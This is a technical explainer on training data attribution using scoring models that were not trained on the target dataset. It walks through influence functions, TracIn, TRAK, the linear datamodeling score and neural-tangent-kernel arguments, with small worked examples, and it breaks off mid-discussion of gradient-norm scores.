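# Training data attribution with models that were not trained on the target dataset

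## What does an attribution score measure, and which model is it computed on?

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example affects a model's predictions. For a given prediction, such as an image classifier's answer on one photograph, an attribution method gives every training example a score. The score is positive if the example pushed the model towards the right answer and negative if it pushed the model away from it. Engineers use these scores to find wrongly labelled data and to choose what to train on. Researchers use them to look for the documents from which a language model learned a fact, and some have proposed them as a basis for paying the people whose work went into a training set.

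Nearly all of these methods need a model already trained on the data in question, and some need several. Training these models takes a lot of compute, and anyone using the scores to decide what to train on would like to have them before training. One shortcut is to compute the scores on other weights, such as a network's random initial weights or those of a general-purpose model not yet adapted to the data. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) reported in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that scores computed this way remain informative on several tasks.

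Three terms help in judging that claim. The target dataset is the set of examples to be scored. The target model is the model trained on that dataset whose behaviour we want to explain or improve. The scoring model is the model whose weights are used to compute the scores. In the standard setting, the scoring model is the target model itself or a set of models trained in the same way.

### The leave-one-out question

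Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one training example had been missing. The direct way to find out is to train the model on all the data and record its loss (a number for how wrong it is) on a test example, then delete one training example, retrain from scratch, and record the loss again. The difference between the two losses is the leave-one-out effect of the deleted example. Measuring this effect for every training example in CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training photographs, would take 50,000 further training runs, so in practice researchers usually estimate the effect.

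Apart from the computation required, measuring an example's influence by deleting it and retraining the model has two problems. First, if the dataset holds two copies of the same photograph, deleting one changes almost nothing, even though the pair may matter a great deal. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) makes this objection. Second, two training runs on identical data produce different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random, and this variation can easily hide the effect of one example among thousands. Removing hundreds of examples at once reduces both problems, and researchers now usually test attribution methods this way.

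### What a gradient contributes

The estimates all rest on gradients. The gradient of the loss on an example is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight goes up. Training by gradient descent moves the weights a small step the opposite way. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\eta$ for the step size and $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss on example $z$, one step on $z$ is

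$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

The same step changes the loss on a test example by roughly $-\eta\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If a toy model with two weights has a test gradient of (1, 1) and a training gradient of (2, 1), the dot product is 3, so a step of size 0.01 lowers the test loss by about 0.03. A training example with gradient (−2, 1) gives a dot product of −1, so a step of the same size on it raises the test loss by about 0.01. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, interprets the sign the same way.

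### Three formulas and what they take for granted

The influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect directly. With the sign chosen so that helpful examples come out positive, it is

$$\text{IF}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

and dividing by the number of training examples $n$ gives the estimated rise in test loss when $z$ goes. Here $\hat\theta$ are the weights that minimise the average training loss and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of that average loss. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as a measure of how far the other training points resist the removal of $z$. Where they barely constrain the weights, one example can move the model a long way.

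The derivation assumes that $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss. At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the training examples sum to zero. Removing one example leaves a small nonzero sum, and $H^{-1}$ converts that sum into the shift in weights that leads to the new minimum. Away from a minimum, the gradients do not sum to zero, so further training would change the weights even if $z$ were kept, and the formula no longer compares two finished models. The derivation also assumes that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Deep networks do not meet all of these assumptions. Koh and Liang argued that the scores are still useful, and practitioners commonly add a small constant to the diagonal of $H$ so that the inverse exists.

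TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, drops the convergence assumption because it starts from a different question. Imagine a training run that uses one example per step. Whenever the test loss falls or rises, credit the change to the example used in that step. The credits then add up exactly to the total fall in test loss from the first step to the last. This is bookkeeping on a run that took place, with no example removed. Nobody can afford to keep the weights from every step, so the practical version uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$ and the dot product from above:

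$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_{t_i}).$$

This method assumes a recorded training trajectory, small steps and something close to plain gradient descent. Its idealised version uses batches of one example, which the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic in practice. Using only a few checkpoints reduces accuracy further.

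Garima and colleagues also offer a second reading of their formula, in which the sum estimates the influence an example would have had if training had visited it at each saved checkpoint. On that reading, an example from outside the training set can legitimately be scored. This is probably the closest the original papers come to justifying the use of a model that was never trained on the data, but it covers only the effect of a few single visits, not of a whole training run. They also advise against using checkpoints from the very beginning of training, where the loss fluctuates, and warn that the final checkpoint alone may give noisy results.

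The third method is TRAK, from Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*. It replaces the network with a much simpler model for which a good leave-one-out formula has existed for decades. The steps are these:

1. Choose as the output $f$ the log-odds that the model gives to the correct class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and approximate $f$ by a straight line in the weights around the trained values. The network then behaves like a logistic regression (a linear classifier) whose inputs are the gradients of $f$.
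2. Multiply each gradient, which may have millions of entries, by a random matrix $P$ that shrinks it to a few hundred or a few thousand. Random projection roughly preserves dot products. The result, $\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla f(z,\theta)$, is the example's gradient feature.
3. Apply a simplified form of the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression.
4. Repeat for $M$ models, each trained on a different random subset of the data, and average.
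5. Shrink all scores towards zero, so that the smallest become exactly zero.

For a single model, step 3 gives one score per training example:

$$\tau(z_{\text{test}}) = \phi(z_{\text{test}})^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top Q.$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the gradient features of the training examples. The matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ takes the place of the inverse Hessian in the influence function. The diagonal matrix $Q$ contains one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct label of each training example, so examples that the model still gets wrong have more weight.

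TRAK assumes a trained model around which the straight-line approximation holds, and preferably an ensemble of such models. Park and colleagues averaged over models because the data cannot explain differences between runs that use different random seeds. In principle, a model trained on half the data can score only the examples in that half, but Park and colleagues got marginally better results when every model scored every example. With half-sized subsets, half of the scores in an ordinary TRAK average therefore already come from models that were not trained on the example being scored, although those models were trained on many other examples from the same dataset.

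*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) writes all three methods as the product of a test gradient, a matrix and a training gradient. TracIn replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and sums over checkpoints. Any of these formulas can be evaluated at any weights, trained or not, so the paper treats the training epoch of the scoring checkpoint as a setting that the user picks, and one that the literature has largely overlooked. At random initialisation, which is epoch zero, the formulas still produce scores, but the derivations that gave those scores a meaning no longer apply, so their quality has to be measured.

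### The linear datamodeling score

The usual yardstick is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK. It extends the leave-one-out question from single examples to large subsets. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, typically half of it. Train a fresh model on each and record its output on a test example. Separately, predict that output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS for that test example is

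$$\text{LDS}(\tau,z) = \rho\Big(\{f(z,\theta(S_j))\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau(z)_i\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big),$$

where $\theta(S_j)$ are the weights after training on $S_j$ and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists. The reported figure is an average over many test examples.

Suppose a training set has four examples with attribution scores A = 4, B = 1, C = −1 and D = −3, and someone retrains the model on four subsets of two examples each.

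| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 1 |
| B, D | −2 | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| C, D | −4 | 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their squares sum to 2, so Spearman's formula gives $1 - \frac{6\times 2}{4\times(4^2-1)} = 0.8$. Multiplying every score by ten would not change this result. Adding a constant to every score would not change it either, because the subsets are the same size. LDS measures how well the scores order the subsets, not how accurately they predict the size of the effects.

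Four subsets are far too few. Of the 24 ways to order four items, four give a correlation of 0.8 or better, so random scores would do this well one time in six. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained five models on each, for a total of 500 training runs. The software library in *dattri* (2024) uses 50 models, each trained on its own random half of the data, and Zhang and colleagues took retrained models from that library. This difference matters when comparing papers, because a single run per subset leaves more random variation in the "true" outputs, which lowers the LDS of every method. LDS values are low in any case. Random scores average zero and a perfect method would get 1, while in Park and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, TRAK with 20 trained models reached 0.271 and TracIn reached 0.056.

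Several models are trained per subset because LDS is meant to test scores against an average over training runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) repeats each subset with several random seeds and compares the scores with the estimated expected output. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) includes the expectation over training randomness in the definition. If two people train the same network on the same data with different seeds, their models may disagree about a photograph, but the average used in LDS is the same for both. Scores that match this average perfectly would therefore not help explain the disagreement.

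Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LDS does not evaluate attribution for one specific checkpoint, which they say makes it an odd test for methods such as TracIn that follow a single run. LDS probably overrates scores computed without training. Random weights cannot contain information about how a later training run happened to go, and LDS does not penalise this omission because it averages over runs. A high LDS from an untrained network would support a claim about a type of network trained in a certain way on certain data, but it would not be enough to explain why a specific deployed model gave a particular answer.

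Other researchers have built tests for the single-model question. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) fixes every source of randomness, so that the same data always produce the same weights. Differentiating a model's prediction backwards through the whole training run then estimates the effect of removing data almost perfectly, but it requires a separate pass through training for every prediction. The paper's LDS compares these estimates with retraining under the same fixed randomness, so it is a different quantity from the average over seeds. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where only the finished model is available, and proposes measuring how that model responds to further training.

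LDS also tests only sums of individual scores. Individual scores cannot represent the effect of two examples that matter only jointly, as near-duplicates do. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) shows that summing individual scores can lose information that a nonlinear prediction for the whole subset preserves.

### Three ways to leave the standard setting

Experimenters have tried at least two quite different conditions in which the model was not trained on the target dataset, and the same papers often include a third condition.

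| Scoring model | Training it has had | What differs from the standard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised model | None | No training on any data |
| Pretrained model | General data only | No training on the target dataset |
| Proxy model | The target dataset, or part of it | A different model from the target |

With random weights, the scores can depend only on the architecture, the inputs and the labels. In logistic regression, for example, Koh and Liang's formula includes a factor that grows with the model's error on the training example, so badly fitted examples count for more. If all the weights are zero, the model gives every example a probability of one half, and the factor is the same for all of them. Similarly, at random weights the entries of the matrix $Q$ in TRAK no longer indicate which examples a trained model would fit poorly. The scores may still be useful without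 this information. When Park and colleagues removed $Q$ from TRAK on CIFAR-2, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, the LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.391, whereas removing the matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$ lowered it to 0.056. But they used trained models throughout, so these results leave open the harder question of whether gradients taken at random weights resemble those of a trained model at all.

A pretrained model is better suited to attribution than a randomly initialized one because it is the starting point of the run that will produce the target model. Its gradients on the target dataset are the ones that the first step of fine-tuning (further training on the target data) would use. It has also learned from general data, which may include text similar or even identical to text in the target dataset. Good attribution scores from a pretrained language model are therefore weak evidence that a randomly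 initialized model would give good scores too.

A proxy has been trained on the target dataset. If using one reduces compute, that is because it is smaller or already available, but the scores then come from a different model than the one being studied. If a small network's scores suit a large one, this shows that two trained networks depend on their data in similar ways, but not whether training was necessary. Some data-selection methods fall between using a trained proxy and using a model with no training on the target dataset. They start with a warmup, a short training run on a small random sample of that dataset, and then compute scores. Even a brief warmup means that the scoring model no longer belongs in the "no training" row.

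Zhang and colleagues cover all three cases. They describe five scenarios, and in each they assume that the person computing scores has the full training set. In Scenarios 1 to 4, the developer withholds the target model, and they propose training a proxy. These scenarios differ in whether outsiders know the target's architecture and whether they can query it. In Scenario 5, "Attribution Without Training", the target model's full configuration is known but no trained copy exists. They propose using either random weights in the same configuration or, if the target will be a fine-tuned model, the public checkpoint from before fine-tuning. The label "Attribution Without Training" therefore covers two of the three cases, and at one point they even call pretrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, "the untrained model".

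The paper concedes that Scenario 5 departs from the theory behind many attribution methods, particularly the influence function's assumption that the model has converged. Its only reason for expecting useful scores anyway is that gradients at random or pretrained weights can still reflect directions that reduce the loss. This is plausible for the first few steps of training, but extending it to the thousands of steps that follow requires an argument that the gradients do not change too much along the way.

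## Why could a model that has not seen the data say anything about it?

How far gradients at the starting weights resemble later ones is easiest to study in a model where half of every gradient cannot change. Binary logistic regression is such a model. It gives an input $x$ the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$ of having label 1, where $w$ are the weights. The gradient of its usual loss on an example with label $y$ (0 or 1) is

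$$\nabla L = (p-y)\,x.$$

The factor $p-y$ is the residual, the amount by which the prediction misses the label. The other factor is simply the input. The dot product of a test gradient and a training gradient, which is the basic attribution score, is therefore

$$\text{score} = (p_{\text{test}}-y_{\text{test}})\,(p_i-y_i)\,(x_{\text{test}}\cdot x_i).$$

Training changes the two residuals and leaves the inner product of the inputs alone.

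### Three training points

This example scores three training points against the test point (1, 1), which has label 1, at two settings of the weights. At zero weights, every predicted probability is one half, so the test residual is −0.5. At weights (2, 0), which stand in for a model after some training, the test residual is −0.119.

| Training point | Label | Inner product with test point | Residual at (0, 0) | Score at (0, 0) | Residual at (2, 0) | Score at (2, 0) |
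|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.018 | 0.004 |
| B = (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.060 |
| C = (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.119 | 0.028 |

In this model, the scores have the same signs whatever the weights. A probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the residual is always negative for label 1 and positive for label 0. The sign of the score therefore depends only on whether the two labels agree and whether the inner product is positive. At zero weights, the score is a quarter of the inner product, with a minus sign if the labels differ, so an untrained logistic regression gives a score based on how similar the two inputs are and whether their labels match.

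The ranking changes with the weights. At zero weights, A and C tie for the largest effect and B has the smallest. At (2, 0), B has the largest effect and A has almost none, because the model now fits A well but still gives B a probability of one half.

If the model reaches (2, 0) in a single gradient step from zero, the scores at zero account exactly for the result, so they should not be treated as an approximation of the scores at (2, 0). The gradient step on the sum of the three losses moves the weights in the direction (1.5, 0), and a step size of 4/3 takes them to (2, 0). This raises the test point's log-odds from 0 to 2. A and C each contribute 4/3 to the rise and B contributes −2/3, in the same proportions as their scores at zero. The scores at (2, 0) describe the effect of the next step, and A's score is small there because the first step has already reduced its residual. B's residual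 is still large, so its share would grow in a longer run, which is why TracIn adds up scores from several checkpoints.

A curvature correction brings the two sets of scores closer together. TRAK's correction is the matrix $(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}$, which depends only on the inputs in this example, so training doesn't change it. With the matrix included, the TRAK scores of A, B and C are 0.11, −0.22 and 0.28 at zero weights, and 0.004, −0.22 and 0.066 at (2, 0). Both sets now rank the points C, A, B from most helpful to most harmful. Adding the scores within each pair of points also ranks the three pairs the same way in both sets, so the two sets would get the same LDS. Three points are weak evidence, but the matrix also mattered more than $Q$ in Park and colleagues' tests on trained networks.

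### When the starting gradients fix the outcome

In a neural network, the output $f(x;\theta)$ replaces $w\cdot x$, and the chain rule again splits the gradient of the loss into two factors. The first is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which corresponds to the residual. The second is $\nabla f(x;\theta)$, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which corresponds to the input. Unlike the input, this second factor also depends on the weights, so training can change both factors.

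Suppose for the moment that it doesn't. If the weights stay close to their starting values $\theta_0$, a straight line approximates the network well:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

This is the linearised network. It is linear in the weights, like logistic regression before the probabilities are computed, but its "inputs" are gradients with one entry per weight. The inner products of these gradients form the empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK):

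$$K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0).$$

A gradient step of size $\eta$ on training example $x_i$, with residual $r_i$, changes the output on any other input $x$ by $-\eta\,r_i\,K(x,x_i)$. If the gradients never move, every later step has the same form with the same $K$, and only the residuals differ. Adding up all the steps gives

$$f_{\text{trained}}(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+\sum_i\alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

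where $\alpha_i$ collects $-\eta$ times the residuals from every visit to example $i$. The residuals are predictable as well, because each step changes each of them by an amount that $K$ fixes in advance. For squared loss, training until the error reaches zero leads to a closed formula, provided that the matrix $K(X,X)$ has an inverse:

$$f_{\text{trained}}(x)=f(x;\theta_0)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(y-f(X;\theta_0)\big).$$

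Here $X$ stands for all the training inputs and $y$ for their labels. This is kernel regression, and everything on the right-hand side is available before training starts.

Suppose we fit a linear model to points A and B from the table with squared loss, starting from zero weights, with targets of 1 for A and −1 for B. The kernel matrix has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the test point's kernel values with A and B are 2 and 1. The formula predicts $2\times\frac{1}{4}-1=-0.5$ for the test point, and 0.5 without B. The leave-one-out effect of B is therefore exactly 1, and we can compute it without training the model. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (Wang, Lin et al., 2024) uses the same formula in place of repeated fine-tuning runs.

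There is a gap between this result and the scores that people actually compute at starting weights. A fixed kernel means that the starting gradients *contain* enough information to work out the trained model. A single gradient product at the start uses only part of that information, because it takes the residuals from before the first step. Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, make the division explicit for the influence function. With squared loss and a standard approximation to the Hessian, the influence of training example $i$ on prediction $j$ is roughly

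$$-\,r_i\,\big[K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{ji},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. They evaluate both factors at trained weights. If the kernel stayed fixed during training, only the residual $r_i$ would need a trained model.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that the kernel stays fixed when the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights are suitably scaled, and the learning rate is very small. Such a network has so many weights that each needs to change only slightly to produce the required change in output. Networks used in practice have finite width and train with large steps, so experiments are needed to tell whether their kernels stay fixed.

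### Features that training creates

A network with three weights is enough to show how the assumption fails. Let the output be $f(x)=v\,(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is a pair of first-layer weights and $v$ is a single second-layer weight. Its kernel is

$$K(x,x')=v^2\,(x\cdot x')+(u\cdot x)(u\cdot x').$$

The network starts with $v=1$ and $u=(0,0)$ and trains on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1. Their inner product and kernel value are both zero, so a score computed at the start gives each example no influence on the other. Training raises both entries of $u$. When $u$ reaches (1, 1), the kernel value is 1, because a step on either example now increases $v$ and with it the output on the other. The network has learned that the two inputs have something in common, which the starting gradients did not show.

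Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how much this matters in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. After a chosen number of epochs, they froze the gradients and continued training only the linearised network. Freezing at epoch zero gives the kernel of the random starting weights. Compared with that, freezing after three or four epochs cut the error by at least a factor of three. Freezing after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 epochs gave about the same accuracy as training the full network.

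The kernel changed fastest in the first two or three epochs, then changed at a slower, steady rate. Large training steps only partly explained this. When Fort and colleagues repeated the comparison with a very low learning rate, the ordinary network still beat a copy linearised in those first few epochs. They also copied a network at different points in training and trained the copies on different random orderings of the data. Copies made at the very start ended up in separate low-error regions of weight space, while copies made a few epochs later ended up in the same one.

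These results weaken the kernel argument at random weights, but they do not settle whether such a kernel is useful for attribution. Fort and colleagues measured how well a frozen kernel classifies photographs, and a kernel that makes three times as many errors might still rank subsets of the data tolerably well. Most of the improvement came within the first 2% of training, which is encouraging for using a warmup, although their early epochs used the whole training set and a warmup uses only a sample.

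Kaplan and colleagues found a much larger gap in a different setting. They trained a network to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from its chemical composition alone, then ran kernel regression with the network's gradients from before and after training. The network's average error was 2.11 kelvin. Kernel regression had an average error of 2.24 kelvin with the gradients from after training and 21.7 with those from before. The average temperature was about 17.5 kelvin, so predicting zero for every material would have been more accurate than using the untrained network's gradients. This poor result probably reflects how the regression was fitted as well as what the gradients contained, so the tenfold gap is not a reliable measure of what training adds.

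Their comparison of distances between materials is more informative. Before training, the kernel largely reproduced the distances between the chemical formulas. After training, it placed CeCoIn₅ close to YbRh₂Si₂. These two compounds share no elements, but physicists group them together because their electrons behave similarly. As in the three-weight network, but at full scale, two inputs with no overlap became related only through training. A score from random weights will tend to miss training examples that matter because of such learned relations.

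*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) takes the objection further and argues that no single moment in training is enough to measure an example's influence. Its starting point is that a deep network's loss has connected regions of equally good weights, where the Hessian has no inverse. Singular learning theory, the branch of statistics for such models, predicts that they learn in distinct stages. An example's influence can then depend on the stage at which the model sees it, but the standard influence function assumes that order doesn't matter. If this is right, scores computed at the starting weights describe the first stage at best, and scores computed only at the end are also incomplete.

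### Why fine-tuning fits the assumption better

If a pretrained model can nearly do the new task already, its residuals are small, so fine-tuning moves its weights only a little and tends to change its gradients less. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) formalised this intuition in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They say that fine-tuning shows "kernel behaviour" if a linear approximation captures the change in output at each step and the gradients stay roughly the same as before training. They proved that both conditions hold for sufficiently wide networks on tasks where the pretrained model's residuals shrink to zero as its width grows.

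That condition explains why prompts matter so much in their work. To classify a film review, one can attach a new, untrained output layer to the model, but then the residuals start out large however good the model is. Alternatively, one can append "It was ___." to the review and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" in the gap. The model filled gaps like this in pretraining, so it can already partly do the task.

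Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a language model pretrained to fill in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per label. Kernel regression with the pretrained model's gradients consistently reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 of the tasks. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, kernel regression scored 88.3% and fine-tuning scored 89.0% with 16 examples per label. Fine-tuning showed kernel behaviour on only eight of those 12 tasks.

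The difference between 12 and eight matters for attribution because, on the other four tasks, the kernel solves the problem about as well as fine-tuning does but in a different way. Its scores may therefore explain the kernel's predictions better than they explain the fine-tuned model's. For example, the kernel performed consistently on AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam, the optimiser most often used for language models, did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues think the learning rate was the cause, because the setting that gave the best accuracy also moved the model further from its starting point.

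Five tasks, TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI and MPQA, consistently failed to show kernel behaviour. On TREC, which asks for the type of a question, kernel regression reached 56.0% with 16 examples per label, while fine-tuning reached 80.3%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that bad prompts are the cause. The TREC prompt was little more than a colon, and on MNLI and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, putting the word "Maybe" between the two sentences produced ungrammatical text. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Kernel regression did poorly on MNLI and SNLI even though the pretrained model started well above chance, and it mostly did adequately on QNLI, where the pretrained model started near chance. Malladi and colleagues call the results on these sentence-pair tasks a deeper mystery. Without a prompt, kernel regression fell up to 16 percentage points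 behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been about three.

The criterion for the straight-line approximation was also generous, since a task passed if the linearised model recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The experiments cover one model and small training sets, and the theory for Adam applies only to the early part of training. Adam's updates depend little on the size of a gradient, so the matching kernel replaces one of the two gradients in each dot product with the signs of its entries. Strictly speaking, someone who scores data with ordinary dot products and then fine-tunes with Adam is using the kernel of a different optimiser, although this made little difference on most tasks in these experiments.

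More recent work puts limits on how far a fine-tuned model can drift. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, accept that linear behaviour does not always appear by itself, and encourage it by adding a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ for moving away from the pretrained weights. For squared loss with a constant penalty, they show that after training for time $t$

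$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert\;\le\;2\,\ell\;\lVert f_{\theta_0}(X)-Y\rVert\;\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $\ell$ limits how fast the outputs can change as the weights move. The middle factor is the pretrained model's error on the new task, so halving that error halves the distance that the bound allows. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the last factor becomes $t$ and the bound grows for as long as training continues. With a penalty it levels off. The remedy has a price, since too strong a penalty hurts the fine-tuned model. It also changes which model gets trained: scores that suit a penalised run need not suit the ordinary run that someone wanted to explain.

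Measurements of the straight-line approximation can make it look more accurate than it is. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026) uses gradients at the starting weights to estimate how a model would perform after training on different subsets, and reports average errors between 0.4% and 2.4% on four kinds of task. But these percentages compare the error with the whole output. Attribution is about the change that training produced, so the error should be compared with that change. If fine-tuning moves an output from 10 to 10.2 and the approximation gives 10.1, the error is only about 1% of the output but half of the change.

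### Do untrained gradients point towards lower loss?

Zhang, Deng and colleagues do not rely on the kernel argument. Zhang and colleagues argue more modestly that untrained gradients still point towards lower loss. This is true almost by definition, because a small enough step against any nonzero gradient lowers the loss. That was enough for the example with A, B and C, where the whole training run was one step.

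Every example has a gradient that points towards lower loss on its own label, even a useless example such as a photograph with the wrong label. In binary logistic regression at zero weights, flipping a label changes the residual from −0.5 to 0.5 and leaves its square at 0.25, so an example's score on itself is the same whether its label is right or wrong. Its gradient's length, which some researchers use to rank examples at initialisation, doesn't change either. If scores from random weights do find mislabelled data, the fact that gradients point towards lower loss can't be the whole explanation.

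Early gradients may also align for uninteresting reasons. Suppose the logistic regression has an intercept, which amounts to adding a constant 1 to every input. At zero weights, this adds 0.25 to the score of every pair with matching labels and subtracts 0.25 from every pair with different labels. Training on one photograph of a cat then helps the model classify another, even if the two have nothing else in common, because it makes the model answer "cat" more often. This could be enough for an LDS above zero, since random halves of a dataset differ slightly in how many cats they contain. An untrained network should therefore be compared with a simple measure of input similarity that also accounts for labels, which is a much harder baseline to beat than random scores.

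For pretrained models, the modest argument is hardly needed because the kernel argument gives a sharper prediction. If fine-tuning barely changes the gradients, scores from before and after it should be about equally good. Zhang and colleagues' result for GPT-2 fits this prediction. When they used TRAK to score WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, the LDS was 0.1821 for the pretrained model and 0.1613 for the fine-tuned one. The pretrained model's slightly higher LDS could be due to chance, or to fine-tuning shrinking the residuals of examples that had already influenced the model, as happened to A. Neither explanation applies to a network with random weights, whose gradients change most in the first few epochs.

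## Do randomly initialised networks give informative scores?

Zhang and colleagues tested scores computed from random weights on three models. Two of them, a logistic regression and a three-layer network, classified handwritten digits from MNIST. The third, a small image classifier called ResNet-9, distinguished cats from dogs on CIFAR-2.

The scores came from TRAK, the influence function, TracIn and representer point selection. Representer point selection writes a network's output as a sum over training examples. Each term multiplies the derivative of the example's loss by the example's similarity to the test input in the network's last hidden layer. TracIn normally sums over several checkpoints, but here it used a single set of weights. TRAK averaged over several random networks, up to 100 on MNIST.

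### Predicting retrained models

To compute the LDS, Zhang and colleagues used 5,000 training examples, 500 test examples and 50 retrained models. TRAK's LDS was above zero and rose as they added more random networks. The influence function and TracIn also scored above zero but did worse than TRAK, possibly because they are weaker on trained models too. Representer point selection was close to random. Its derivation assumes that the weights are at a stationary point of the loss, which is not true of random weights, but the influence function relies on much the same assumption and still did better than random.

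In their text, Zhang and colleagues compare these scores only with zero, which is a weak baseline. In the same paper, TRAK with ten trained ResNet-9 models reached an LDS of 0.32 on CIFAR-2. When they used scores from a trained logistic regression to predict the same ResNet-9 outputs, the LDS was 0.05. The gradient features of a two-class logistic regression are the pixels, with a sign that depends on the label, so 0.05 is roughly what pixel similarity and matching labels can achieve without a neural network. An untrained ResNet-9 would have to exceed 0.05 to show that its random layers contribute anything, and reach 0.32 to match the trained models.

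With 50 subsets, sampling error alone moves the rank correlation for a single test example by about 0.14 in either direction. Averaging over 500 test examples reduces this error, but by less than 500 independent tests would, because the true outputs for all the examples come from the same 50 retrained models.

The improvement with ensemble size is better evidence that the scores are informative than the comparison with zero. If the scores were pure noise, averaging more of them would still give noise. Averaging removes the variation from the random draw of weights and, for a wide network, leaves a fixed measure of how similar two inputs are. The result therefore fits the idea that an untrained network works as a similarity measure, but is weaker support for the idea that its scores predict what training will do.

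Zhang and colleagues also ran a brittleness test, which measures how many top-scored training examples must be removed before a prediction changes. They trained the three-layer network on 500 images from either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, and picked 100 test images that the network classified correctly. For each test image, they removed the training images with the highest positive scores, retrained the network and checked whether it now misclassified the test image. All four methods beat removing images at random, whether the scores were computed with random or trained weights.

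Random removal is a weak baseline here. A set of 500 MNIST images has about 50 of each digit. If a test image shows a 7, the images with the highest scores at random weights will mostly be other 7s, because matching labels tend to make a score positive. Removing 50 of them could leave almost no 7s to train on, whereas removing 50 images at random takes away about five. Even representer point selection passed this test, despite its near-random LDS. A fairer comparison would remove the same-label training images that look most like the test image.

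### Gradient norms and a checkpoint bug

The remaining test was label-error detection. Zhang and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 1,000 examples and ranked the examples by self-influence, which is an example's attribution score on itself. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example scores higher than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 0.5. With random weights, TRAK again did best, the influence function and TracIn were also above 0.5, and representer point selection was close to 0.5.

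This is harder to accept than the LDS result, because a well-known earlier claim about the same kind of score turned out to be wrong. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed ranking training examples by the expected length of their gradients, which they called the GraNd score:

$$\text{GraNd}_t(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla L(x,y;\theta_t)\rVert.$$

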